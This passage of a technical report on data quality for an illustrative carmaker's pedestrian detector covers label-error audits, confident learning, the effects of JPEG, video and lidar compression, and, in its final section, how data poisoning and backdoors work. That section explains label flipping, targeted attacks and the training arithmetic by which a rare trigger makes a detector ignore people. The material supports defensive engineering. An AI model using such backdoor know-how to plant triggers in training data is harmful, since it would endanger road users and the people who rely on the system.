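By this rule, finding no missing boxes in a sample of 150 distant night pedestrians would be enough to show that fewer than 2 per cent of them lack a box. The carmaker uses a sample of 2,000 and accepts up to 28 missing boxes because the smaller audit would reject too much good work. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a sample of 150 has only a 22 per cent chance of having no missing boxes, whereas a sample of 2,000 has about a 97 per cent chance of passing.

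Each subgroup needs its own sample. If distant night pedestrians make up 4 per cent of all pedestrians, a general sample of 300 contains about 12 of them. Even if all 12 labels are correct, the error rate in that subgroup could be as high as 22 per cent (by the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for such small samples). To claim a rate below 1 per cent in each of five subgroups, the auditor must check 300 labels from each and find no errors, or about 460 from each for 95 per cent confidence in all five claims together. Errors do cluster in practice. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* reports that two pathologists reviewed 1,555 randomly chosen tissue images and that their overall agreement with the labels was good, but three of the eight tissue types had relatively high error rates.

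Three practical mistakes can make an audit worthless:

- **Sampling boxes.** An auditor who looks only at existing boxes will never find a missing one. The auditor has to sample images and search them from scratch.
- **Sampling neighbouring frames.** Labels of one person in successive frames are not independent, so the sample should include each encounter only once.
- **Assuming a perfect auditor.** If the auditor notices only half of the errors, 300 apparently clean labels support "below 2 per cent" at best. The carmaker can measure this by secretly deleting 50 known boxes and counting how many the auditor restores.

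An attacker who changes labels deliberately can choose too few for such a sample to catch.

### Confident learning step by step

An audit measures the error rate but finds only the errors in its sample. To search the whole dataset, engineers can use a model to flag suspect labels. The best-known method is *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). It assigns whole examples to classes, so the carmaker would first cut its images into patches labelled "pedestrian" or "background".

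1. Split the patches into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three and record its probabilities for the fourth, then repeat until every patch has a prediction. A classifier that had trained on a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
2. Set a threshold for each class by averaging the probability of that class over all patches with that label. Suppose this gives 0.70 for pedestrians and 0.75 for background.
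3. Assign each patch to a class whose threshold its probability reaches, choosing the more probable one if it reaches both. Leave it out if it reaches neither. A patch with the label "background" and a pedestrian probability of 0.82 is therefore a suspected missing pedestrian.
4. Scale the counts up to the full number of patches with each label, and use them to estimate the error rate.
5. Rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus that of the likeliest alternative, and review those with the lowest results first.

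Suppose the carmaker gets these counts:

| Given label | Assigned to pedestrian | Assigned to background | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 380 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Background | 45 | 900 | 55 | 1,000 |

Among the assigned patches, 20 of the 400 labelled "pedestrian" and 45 of the 945 labelled "background" seem to have the wrong label. These counts scale to 25 in 500 and about 48 in 1,000, which gives an estimated error rate of 73 in 1,500, or 4.9 per cent.

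Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that their method finds label errors exactly under certain conditions, but they assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. This assumption fits night driving poorly, because annotators miss distant people in the dark far more often than near ones by day. The classifier is also less sure about distant people in the dark. If it gives a distant, unlabelled person a pedestrian probability of 0.5, that patch reaches neither threshold and nobody reviews it. Separate thresholds for distant night patches might catch it. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) ran the procedure separately for each group, which found more of the errors and flagged fewer correct labels, though only on synthetic data.

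Systematic errors are a worse problem. If 1,000 of the 1,250 people with bicycles are unlabelled, the classifier learns that image patches showing a person with a bicycle are background with a probability of 0.8. Its predictions then make the 1,000 missing labels look correct and the 250 correct labels look suspect.

Methods for finding errors in bounding boxes have also performed poorly on real mistakes. In the 2026 re-annotation, a simple method did better than three specialised ones. It took a detector's predictions that matched no existing label and ranked them by confidence. At its best setting on KITTI, 57 per cent of the predictions it flagged pointed to real label errors, and it found 62 per cent of all errors. On Cityscapes the figures were 28 and 44 per cent. Reviewing every unmatched prediction would have found nearly all the errors, but would have required roughly 50 to 250 checks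 for each one. In the 2025 study, automatic search failed to find up to 66 per cent of the unlabelled KITTI pedestrians when the team included small figures.

### What researchers found in public datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to find likely label errors, then had five crowd workers check each one. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the ten test sets, including 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. Correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that had ranked first by the old labels fell to 29th and the last rose to first, apparently because the strongest models had learned the annotators' mistakes.

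Experts also examined ImageNet pictures that the method had not selected and judged 16 per cent of those labels wrong, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 per cent. Volkov and colleagues later estimated about 12 per cent. Much of the gap arises because the earlier estimate counts photographs that show two valid classes as errors. Without those cases, the experts' results imply about 9 per cent. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of skin images, counts a label as an error only if medical crowd workers judged it "clearly wrong", which makes agreement easier but leaves out subtler mistakes.

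Definitions matter just as much for driving data. The 2026 re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues gives these error rates, relative to the original number of boxes:

| Dataset | Missing, all sizes | Missing, clear and at least 40 pixels tall | Misaligned, all sizes | Wrong class, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
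| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 0.2% |

KITTI's 57.4 per cent includes regions that its creators deliberately left unlabelled, so not all of it is due to carelessness. But a detector trained on those labels still learns to ignore objects in those regions. With the original KITTI labels, the detector RT-DETR-L had an average precision of 78.5, against 29.2 for Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model. With the corrected labels, their scores were 27.3 and 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable across their four datasets. That is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, but a carmaker choosing between these two detectors using KITTI's original labels would have picked the one that scores lower on the corrected labels.

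Other corrections have changed rankings. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a test of whether vision-language models report objects that are not in a picture, and some leading models dropped to the bottom of the main ranking. In medicine, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) found that accounting for annotators' uncertainty often changed which models performed best. It recommends publishing the individual annotations, which a single majority label would hide.

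A small medical audit shows that checking only a model's apparent mistakes can miss label errors. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* had three epidemiologists re-score 84 images for the parasite without seeing the original labels. They sided with the model on 6 of its 11 apparent false alarms and 3 of its 33 apparent misses, so its measured score had penalized it for some answers they judged correct. They also rejected the original label on 5 of 20 control images that the model and the label had both marked negative, which a search for disagreements would have missed.

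### Relabelling suspects instead of deleting them

Many teams automatically delete examples with suspect labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that this can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data does good. But models struggle with rare cases as well as mislabelled ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Among the 1,833 with a clear verdict from human relabelling, 61 per cent had a wrong label, against 11.1 per cent of all images. Deleting these 1,833 pictures would remove about 1,100 wrong labels and 700 correct ones. The correctly labelled pictures include 204 that each show a single object, and a safety engineer would want to keep hard examples like these.

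A better average score after cleaning does not show that the removed examples were mislabelled. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) acknowledges that its method may remove ambiguous but correctly labelled examples, and that the retrained model can still improve because the remaining data are less confusing. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tried several ways of removing suspect training examples, but none improved its model, partly because they also removed useful information and the test set still contained errors.

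Of the carmaker's 10,000 night images, 4,000 have doubtful labels. In the 2021 study, an average of 51 per cent of suspect labels were wrong. At that rate, deleting all 4,000 images would discard nearly 2,000 correctly labelled ones, about a fifth of the night data. If annotators instead redrew and checked every box, and each image showed two people, the job would take about 225 hours, which is modest for a safety-critical system. This estimate uses the 2025 study's rates of 44 seconds to draw a box and 57 to check it with the two simpler questions. A quick yes-or-no check would save money but could make the labels worse, since Penquitt and colleagues found that cheap correction introduced more errors than it removed.

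Engineers should then train one detector on the old labels and one on the new, and compare them on each subgroup, using test labels corrected by people who take no part in tuning either detector. Even after relabelling, the test set will contain some figures that may or may not be people. The team should keep these and calculate the miss rate with and without them. If the detector misses 400 of 4,000 distant night pedestrians, and 30 of those misses are among 40 doubtful figures, the two rates are 10 and 9.3 per cent. If both rates meet the requirement, the team doesn't need to decide whether the doubtful figures are people.

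## Testing lossy compression before accepting it

Some of the carmaker's doubtful figures may be doubtful only because the contractor's staff saw compressed images. The carmaker shrank its archive to a tenth of its size without checking what that removed. It should first have run an impact analysis, a test of what a data operation does to the model's safety-relevant performance, made before anyone accepts the operation. Its engineers allow compression to raise the miss rate for distant night pedestrians by at most 0.3 percentage points. (The carmaker's figures are still illustrative.)

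### How JPEG and video coding lose data

JPEG dates from 1992, and *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026) describes it as still one of the most popular lossy methods. An encoder compresses a photograph in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels. It usually also halves the resolution of the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly.
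2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the 64 pixels of a block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from flat grey through broad waves to fine checks. The amount of each pattern is called its coefficient.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. Long runs of zeros take up almost no space.

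Nearly all the loss happens in the colour reduction and the rounding. To rebuild the image, a decoder multiplies each stored number by its step:

restored coefficient = step × round(original coefficient / step)

With a step of 40, a coefficient of 18 gives 18/40 = 0.45, which rounds to 0, so that pattern disappears from the block. A coefficient of 23 gives 0.575, which rounds to 1 and is decoded as 40. The two values differed by 5 before compression and differ by 40 after it, and no decoder can recover the originals. With a step of 10, both would have been decoded as 20. Users choose a quality setting, usually from 0 to 100, that makes all the steps larger or smaller together.

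Motion JPEG, the simplest kind of video coding, compresses every frame separately in this way. H.264 and its successor H.265 save more space by predicting each block from a similar patch in another frame. The encoder stores a pointer to that patch, then transforms and rounds only the difference between the patch and the real block. If a person in a dark coat steps in front of a dark hedge, the difference may round to zero, and the decoder will show the hedge from an earlier frame. The error can last until the encoder stores another complete frame, so it may affect several of the ten frames in which the carmaker's detector has to find the person. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reported fewer detected objects with H.264 and H.265 than with Motion JPEG, and a far larger drop in overall detection with H.265 than with H.264.

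### Why small, distant people suffer most

People notice broad changes in brightness more readily than fine texture, so the standard JPEG table gives the finer patterns larger steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepN-JPEG*, explained why this can suit a neural network badly. A network learns from any pattern that helps to separate its classes, and a pattern's influence on the learning depends on its coefficient. Once the encoder has rounded a coefficient to zero, the network can learn nothing from it. In their example, a network identified a bird as a junco, then as a robin after the team removed the six finest patterns, although the two pictures look almost the same to a person. (The network was unsure both times, with probabilities of 19 and 16 per cent.)

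Small objects depend heavily on fine patterns, and they also contribute less to every coefficient. At 60 metres, a pedestrian's hand covers 2 × 2 pixels. If it is 15 levels brighter than an even background, on a scale of 0 to 255, and every coefficient is rounded to the nearest multiple of 40, the hand disappears. The flat grey coefficient records only the block's average brightness, so the hand's shape depends on the other 63, and any of those smaller than 20 are rounded to zero. Four pixels with that contrast can't bring any of the 63 above 15, so the decoder returns an even block without the hand. At 20 metres the hand covers 6 × 6 pixels. If it has the same contrast and falls within one block, the largest of the 63 is about 29, so some trace of the hand remains. Rounding also removes faint sensor grain, so a compressed night image may look cleaner to an engineer than the original.

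Experiments on whole objects agree with this arithmetic. Bhowmik, Barker and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Compression*, applied six JPEG settings to thermal road images and found that objects of up to about 32 × 32 pixels were more sensitive to compression than larger ones. *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022) found that heavier video compression raised the minimum size at which a detector could reliably find a person and made fast-moving vehicles harder to detect.

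### Training and testing on both versions

Engineers can train a detector on raw or compressed images and test it on either, which gives four combinations. All four should use the same network, training procedure and labels, with the labels drawn from the raw images. Suppose the carmaker tries all four at ten-to-one compression, with 4,000 distant night pedestrians in the test set, and gets these miss rates.

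| | Tested on raw images | Tested on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on raw images** | 10.0%: the baseline | 13.0%: an existing detector receives compressed images |
| **Trained on compressed images** | 11.2%: the car's camera feeds the detector raw images | 10.2%: the car compresses its images in the same way |

The carmaker compresses images only for storage, and the detector in the car will receive the camera's raw output. The relevant result is therefore the 11.2 per cent from training on compressed images and testing on raw ones, a rise of 1.2 points, or four times the margin. A team that tested only on compressed images would see 10.2 per cent and approve the setting. That test would miss the problem because its images have been rounded in the same way as the training images. On the road, the camera's images will contain grain and texture that were missing from the training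 images.

The 13.0 per cent also matters if the carmaker trains on raw images but tests on stored copies, because the detector would then look worse than it is. Bragato, Neri and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperated Driving*, point out that this combination mixes the effect of lost information with that of the unfamiliar appearance of compressed data. Retraining on compressed images reduces the rise from 3.0 points to 0.2 points, so unfamiliarity probably caused most of it.

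Labelling people on compressed images would distort the comparison, because annotators would miss some of the same blurred people that the detector misses. If they left out 120 of the 408 people missed by the detector when it is trained and tested on compressed images, its measured miss rate would fall from 10.2 to 7.4 per cent, and compression would appear to have improved the detector.

Some cars may compress the camera feed before it reaches the processor. *OASIS* (2026) proposes a system that changes the compression ratio while the car is driving. Engineers would need results for test images compressed at every setting the system can choose, including the heaviest, which it might use on a street full of pedestrians.

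### What the early experiments measured

Liu and colleagues reported results for both mismatched combinations, using AlexNet, an early image classifier, and images compressed about fivefold. Accuracy fell by about 9 per cent when they trained on high-quality images and tested on compressed ones, and by about 5 per cent when they trained on compressed images and tested on high-quality ones. AlexNet is long obsolete, but few later studies have included the second combination, which is the one the carmaker needs. As a remedy, the team designed a step table based on the patterns that networks use. It compressed images about 3.5 times as much as ordinary JPEG at the same accuracy.

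Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression on the Performance*, covered five tasks: labelling every pixel, estimating depth, detecting objects, estimating human poses and recognising actions. They tested existing networks on compressed data, then retrained each network at the same compression level as the test. They reported that retraining recovered performance by up to 78.4 per cent. This figure matches their result for poses at JPEG quality 5, where the score fell from 0.711 to 0.098 and retraining raised it to 0.454. The gain of 0.356 is 78.4 per cent of the new score but only 58 per cent of the score lost to compression, so the reported figure is easy to misread.

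Retraining did not always help. For action recognition, it lowered accuracy at three of the four heavier video compression settings, apparently because the part of the network that analyses motion could hardly learn from compressed video. Poyser and colleagues concluded that compression could "safely reach as high as 85%" with retrained models, but warned that a loss of even 1 or 2 per cent may be unacceptable in safety-critical work. The warning is the better guide for the carmaker, particularly because the researchers did not test the retrained networks on uncompressed images.

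Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, tested a wider range of networks. For the detector Faster R-CNN, average precision was 35.37 on uncompressed images, 35.25 at JPEG quality 90, 34.04 at quality 50 and 20.35 at quality 10. At quality 10, roughly half of the errors were missed objects, the most dangerous kind of error for a pedestrian detector. Retraining raised average precision at that quality to 29.09, while first repairing the images with software tuned to the detector raised it to 31.43.

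The team warned that retraining on JPEG images lowers performance on uncompressed ones. At quality 90, which is close to uncompressed, the effect varied between networks. Retraining raised Faster R-CNN's score from 35.25 to 36.17 but lowered that of one small network for labelling pixels from 29.43 to 24.46. Checking that images look unchanged is not enough. A network for spotting computer-generated pictures fell from 94 per cent accuracy to 53 per cent, little better than guessing, at quality 90, where compressed and original images are nearly identical.

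Bhowmik and colleagues came closer to a full design, testing three of the four combinations of compressed and uncompressed training and test data on 1,360 thermal test images. At the heaviest compression, retraining on compressed images raised their three detectors' scores by about 76 per cent on average. They did not train on compressed images and test on uncompressed ones, so the study does not show how a detector trained on compressed images would perform in a car with an uncompressed feed.

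### Recent results from cameras, lidar, radar and medicine

In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) compared a detector's output on each of 2,126 KITTI images with its output on a modified copy. JPEG quality 90 reduced the files about sixfold and quality 50 about sixteenfold, so the carmaker's ten-to-one setting lies between the two. The effect varied most for small objects. The team counts a modified image as valid only if the detector performs exactly as it did on the original, including repeating any mistakes, such as taking a bush for a car.

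None of the modifications they tried met that definition, so it is too strict for accepting a codec. Its reasoning still holds for test images, because compression that turns a miss into a detection falsifies the evidence as much as compression that turns a detection into a miss. Steinhauser and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals, which would give something like an acceptance margin.

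Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, compressed camera images and lidar scans from nuScenes. Precision dropped most for pedestrians and motorcycles with the camera alone, and for traffic cones and pedestrians with lidar alone. The test set had only 81 samples, so this pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

Bragato and colleagues ran a larger lidar test, though on simulated scans. They trained three detectors on uncompressed scans and tested them on scans compressed with two codecs, G-PCC and Draco. These are the average precisions for one detector, PV-RCNN.

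| Compression | Size of one scan | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,066 KB | 93.5 | 60.2 |
| G-PCC, lightest setting | 33.4 KB | 93.5 | 57.7 |
| G-PCC, second lightest | 15.9 KB | 93.3 | 52.7 |
| Draco, 9-bit positions | 15.4 KB | 85.9 | 15.6 |
| G-PCC, heaviest setting | 1.9 KB | 89.8 | 24.7 |

At the heaviest G-PCC setting, the detector kept 96 per cent of its precision for cars but only 41 per cent for pedestrians. An engineer who checked only cars at 15.9 kilobytes would have seen almost no loss, although precision for pedestrians had already fallen by an eighth. The table also shows why a fixed compression ratio would be a poor rule. The 15.4-kilobyte Draco file is almost the same size as the second-lightest G-PCC file, but it left the detector with less than a third of the precision for pedestrians. The loss also depends on the detector. PointPillars, another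 detector, kept only 20 per cent of its pedestrian precision at the heaviest G-PCC setting. Retraining on compressed scans would probably reduce some of these losses.

*Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026) set two acceptance limits in advance, one of them on the share of original detections that must survive compression. One codec kept 91.0 per cent of detections, which met that limit, but it exceeded the other by a factor of 15. The team later found an error in its scoring program that had affected every count in the first two versions of the work. After the correction, one codec's retention fell from 90.5 to 84.2 per cent, and its pass became a fail. The carmaker should therefore record the version of its scoring program and keep the data needed to run the test again.

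Pathologists scan tissue slides into images so large that they routinely use lossy compression, and many still use JPEG. Poyser and colleagues cite an experiment on detecting the spread of cancer in slides compressed with a related format, JPEG 2000. Retraining on compressed slides gave similar results on higher-quality images and improved performance by up to 59 per cent on low-quality ones. A hospital would still need separate results for the smallest tumours, which may cover as little of a slide as a distant pedestrian does of a road image.

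### Learned codecs and coding for machines

JPEG AI replaces the fixed cosine patterns with a neural network. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) explains that the encoder first separates brightness and colour. Networks then turn the image into compact arrays of numbers, which the encoder rounds and packs using probabilities that another network predicts. The decoder rebuilds the picture with another network. *Overview of Variable Rate Coding in JPEG AI* (2025) quotes the standard's official scope, which is a single compressed stream for both human viewing and computer vision.

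Even with that aim, the carmaker needs an impact analysis. The standard lets manufacturers choose among decoding networks, and *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) reports that the available configurations differ substantially in how much computation they need. Two decoders could therefore produce different pixels from the same file, so the carmaker has to record the decoder as well as the encoder. Some learned codecs, such as VQGAN, which Steinhauser and colleagues tested, also have decoders trained to produce realistic pictures. Such a decoder might replace a person in a dark patch with convincing leaves, and an annotator would have no reason to suspect the change.

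An image's earlier compression also affects how well it recompresses. *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (2026) explains that a JPEG AI model trained on uncompressed images treats the block edges in an old JPEG file as scene detail to be preserved. Removing these edges first with a separate network made encoding about 29 times slower, so the paper also proposes training JPEG AI to compensate for them. If the carmaker buys 200,000 night images in JPEG format and converts them to JPEG AI, their quality will depend on both codecs.

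Other developers design compression for a model and give less weight to how the picture looks. Salamah, Chen and Yang (2026), in *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, kept the JPEG format but trained its settings to suit neural networks. Compared with default JPEG, this raised accuracy by up to 11.60 per cent at the same file size, or reduced file size by up to 80.05 per cent at the same accuracy. These are best cases, but they suggest the carmaker could save a good deal of space without changing its file format.

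The video standards group MPEG began work on coding for machines in July 2019 and runs two tracks, according to *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026). One adapts ordinary video codecs, with tools such as lowering the resolution and treating important regions differently (*Symmetric Entropy-Constrained Video Coding for Machines*, 2025). The other compresses features, the intermediate values that a network computes from an image. *Machines Serve Human* (2025) reports that feature coding often saves much more space because it does not try to preserve every pixel. Discarding the images is a serious drawback for a training archive, because annotators can't relabel them later and a future detector may need features that today's network does not extract.

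A codec that favours one kind of object can make another harder to detect. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) tested a method that sends only selected regions of an aerial image. At low data rates, the method lost about as much precision on larger objects as it gained on tiny ones. About half of the tiny objects were centred outside the regions from which the sender made its selection. If the carmaker used a similar method, the image of a person whom the first detector missed might never be archived, and later detectors could not be trained on it.

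### Proving that the loss is smaller than the margin

Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, tested detectors trained on lossy images against lossless ones, a combination that many other studies omit. Their dataset has 100,000 annotated road images from 14 European countries, available as compressed JPG files and as lossless PNG files. They trained Faster R-CNN on each version and tested every detector on PNG images. In the table below, AP is average precision over a range of thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one. AP50 counts a detection as correct if its overlap score is above 0.5.

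| Measure | Trained on PNG | Trained on JPG | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 30.23 ± 0.09 | 30.02 ± 0.03 | 0.21 |
| AP50 | 54.79 ± 0.06 | 54.34 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |
| AP, pedestrians | 22.32 ± 0.04 | 22.08 ± 0.07 | 0.24 |
| AP, small objects | 7.23 ± 0.04 | 7.14 ± 0.06 | 0.09 |

Alibeigi and colleagues found "no significant performance degradation" and recommend the JPG files for benchmark experiments. That is reasonable advice for researchers comparing detectors, but a safety case needs the stronger claim that the loss in performance is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

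A significance test starts from the assumption that compression does no harm and checks whether the results contradict it. A small or noisy experiment often fails to contradict it even when the harm is real. To prove that a loss is small, engineers start from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and try to rule that out. They succeed if

L + 1.645 × SE < margin

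where L is the measured loss and SE is its standard error. The left-hand side is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the loss.

This example uses an invented margin of 0.5 points and provisionally treats each ± as a standard error. For AP, the standard error of the difference is √(0.09² + 0.03²) = 0.095. The upper limit is 0.21 + 1.645 × 0.095 = 0.37, so AP passes. For AP50, the standard error is √(0.06² + 0.10²) = 0.117 and the upper limit is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.117 = 0.64, so AP50 fails. The measured AP50 loss of 0.45 is below the margin, but the experiment can't rule out a true loss above it.

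Each ± is the standard deviation of three training runs, so it measures how much single runs vary. The standard error of an average of three is smaller by a factor of √3, which makes the standard errors of the two differences 0.055 and 0.067. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so engineers should replace 1.645 with a larger multiplier. A cautious choice is 2.92, from the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. The upper limits then become 0.37 and 0.65, so AP still passes and AP50 still fails.

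On this reading, the AP50 loss is small but almost certainly real, since it is nearly seven standard errors from zero. Alibeigi and colleagues presumably meant "significant" in the everyday sense. If their runs had varied ten times as much, the standard error would be 0.67 and a loss of 0.45 would no longer be statistically significant, but the upper limit on the loss would rise to 2.4 points. A less careful experiment therefore makes it easier to report no significant loss, even though it makes it harder to show that the loss is small.

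The carmaker could not adopt these results even if they had passed on both measures. It cannot calculate the miss rate for distant people at night from average precision. Repeated training runs show how much results vary by chance in training, but not how much they would vary with different test images. Because the team tested every detector on PNG files, the comparison is better evidence for training on JPG images than for testing on them.

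Suppose the carmaker tries a gentler setting of four to one. On raw images of 4,000 distant night pedestrians, a detector trained on compressed images misses 404 and one trained on raw images misses 400, a rise of 0.1 points. The two detectors disagree on 116 people, since any two training runs differ somewhat. Of these, 60 are missed only by the compressed-trained detector and 56 only by the raw-trained one. The standard error of the rise is √(60 + 56), or about 11 people, and its upper limit is about 22 people, or 0.54 points. That is above the 0.3-point margin, so the carmaker can't yet accept the setting. With the same rates among 20,000 such pedestrians, the limit would fall just below 0.3 points. Averaging over several training runs would reduce the number of pedestrians needed.

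### What a standard can require, and what it costs

A standard can require developers to record the codec and every setting that affects the result. For JPEG, that includes the step tables and the colour reduction, because a quality number is not enough. Ehrlich and colleagues note that the quality scale is not part of the JPEG standard and that the file format does not store the setting. Two programs can therefore use different steps for "quality 60". The log that links each compressed copy to its source is the natural place to record these settings and any earlier compression of the images.

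It can also require results for every safety-relevant subgroup, for both false detections and misses. For training data, the report should include all four combinations or explain why the omitted ones don't apply. For example, a developer whose product always receives compressed images has less need for the raw-feed result, but must show that the product's compression matches the test's.

Developers should repeat the impact analysis after any change that could affect the outcome, such as a different camera, detector, codec or setting. If the carmaker updates its encoder and a program confirms that all the decoded images match the old ones pixel for pixel, that check is enough, because the earlier results still hold. A new detector needs the full test, because detectors differ in sensitivity, as PV-RCNN and PointPillars did on the same lidar scans.

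These tests are possible only if somebody has kept raw images. The carmaker's 12.6 terabytes would fit on a single large hard disk, with a second for backup, so deleting the originals would save very little compared with the cost of collecting them. Lossless compression would save some space without affecting the detector. Storing a thousand times as much, 12.6 petabytes, is expensive and may justify lossy compression of most of the archive.

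Such a company could keep raw copies of some images. At the carmaker's scale, all 50,000 test images, all 10,000 night images from the training set and 40,000 other training images would take up 1.2 terabytes. Adding compressed copies of everything would bring the total to about 2.5 terabytes, a fifth of the original archive. Engineers could later train one detector on the 50,000 raw training images and another on their compressed copies, although the drop in performance they measured might differ from the drop with a million images. They should choose the 40,000 at random, before they see any detector's results, because a selection of bright, empty roads would make almost any codec look harmless.

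## How data poisoning works and which attacks to plan for

Compression changes every file in much the same way, so the carmaker can measure the damage on a random selection of images. An attacker might change only 500 images out of a million, and would choose them with care. To decide which attacks to test for, the engineers need to know what somebody could achieve with so few images, and who is in a position to insert them. (The carmaker's figures are illustrative, as before.)

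### What attackers alter and what they want

The simplest attack, label flipping, gives some training examples wrong labels. An attacker with editing rights who deletes pedestrian boxes at random makes the detector worse overall, but can do more harm per image by choosing which images to alter. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) cites an early demonstration in which crafted training points raised the error of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Ordinary testing reveals this kind of damage if the test labels are correct.

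Other attackers want a model that works normally except on one chosen input. Carlini and colleagues tested such an attack by replacing web images to make a model misclassify one picture. The attacker does not need to alter that picture when the model is in use.

A backdoor is more flexible, because the attacker can carry the trigger anywhere. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes narrowly targeted backdoors in models that label every pixel of a road scene. In one, only the object with the trigger disappears from the model's output, and the model labels its neighbours correctly. In another, the trigger works only under a second condition, for example on a red car but not a blue one.

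To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds the trigger to some images and changes their labels. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) distinguishes this from attacks in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. In the second kind of attack, somebody could put posters with an unusual pattern on walls and hedges where nobody is standing. Annotators would correctly draw no boxes there, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack, but the detector might learn that the pattern means "background".

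| Attack | What the attacker alters | Effect on the pedestrian detector | Ordinary test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label changes | Labels | Misses more people everywhere | Worse |
| Chosen examples that lower overall performance | Images, labels or both | Misses more people for each altered image | Worse |
| One chosen input | A few related examples | Misses people at one particular crossing | Normal |
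| Backdoor with changed labels | Adds a trigger and removes the box | Misses anyone with the trigger | Normal |
| Backdoor with correct labels | Adds a trigger where there are no people | The same, but harder to plant | Normal |

### Why training picks up a rare trigger

Suppose the detector gives each patch of an image a score p between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show a pedestrian. A common loss function charges −ln p for a patch with the label "pedestrian" and −ln(1 − p) for one with the label "background". If n patches look alike to the model, and k of them have the label "pedestrian", their total loss is

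−k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = k/n, so the best score is the share of those patches labelled "pedestrian". A detector therefore ignores people pushing bicycles if most of them have no box in the training data.

Suppose each of the million training images shows one pedestrian and 500 boxes are missing. If they are missing at random, the best score for a pedestrian is still 0.9995. If all 500 belong to people wearing a yellow square that nobody else in the data wears, the best score for people with the square is zero. If another 500 people wore the square and had boxes, the best score would be 0.5. Attackers therefore have a good reason to choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary data.

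This calculation assumes that the model can already tell the square apart. To see how training comes to rely on it, consider one adjustable weight, w, that multiplies a signal t. The signal is 1 where the square is present and 0 elsewhere. With y = 1 for "pedestrian" and y = 0 for "background", each patch moves w by an amount proportional to

(y − p) × t

Clean patches have t = 0 and do not move w. Each poisoned patch has y = 0 and, early in training, a score of perhaps 0.95, so it moves w by −0.95 units. If the scores have not yet changed much, the 500 poisoned patches together move w by about −475. If the attacker instead adds random speckle of the same strength, t is +1 in about half of the patches and −1 in the others. Most of the movements then cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.95 × √500, or about 21.

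This sum doesn't include the number of clean images. Doubling the clean data doubles the number of training steps in a pass, but the model still trains on the trigger 500 times. So there is some reason to expect an attack's success to depend on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the data.

The same expression shows why backdoors with correct labels are harder to plant. A wall with a poster already gets a low pedestrian score, say 0.02, so each patch moves w by only 0.02 units, about a fiftieth as much as a mislabelled patch. The attacker therefore needs many more images or a more elaborate alteration.

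Real networks have to form the signal t themselves. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a simplified version of this problem exactly, using a single artificial neuron and idealised data. When the neuron's features were fixed in advance, the necessary trigger strength grew in proportion to π^(−1/2) as the poisoned share π fell. When the neuron could learn a feature, the strength grew only in proportion to π^(−1/4). An attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if the neuron can learn one. In both cases, accuracy on clean data changed only in proportion to π².

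Experiments on three sets of small images confirmed the advantage of learned features. But the theory predicts that with 20 times as much clean data and the same number of poisoned examples, a neuron that learns features would still need a trigger about twice as strong, so a fixed number of poisoned examples may not always be enough.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

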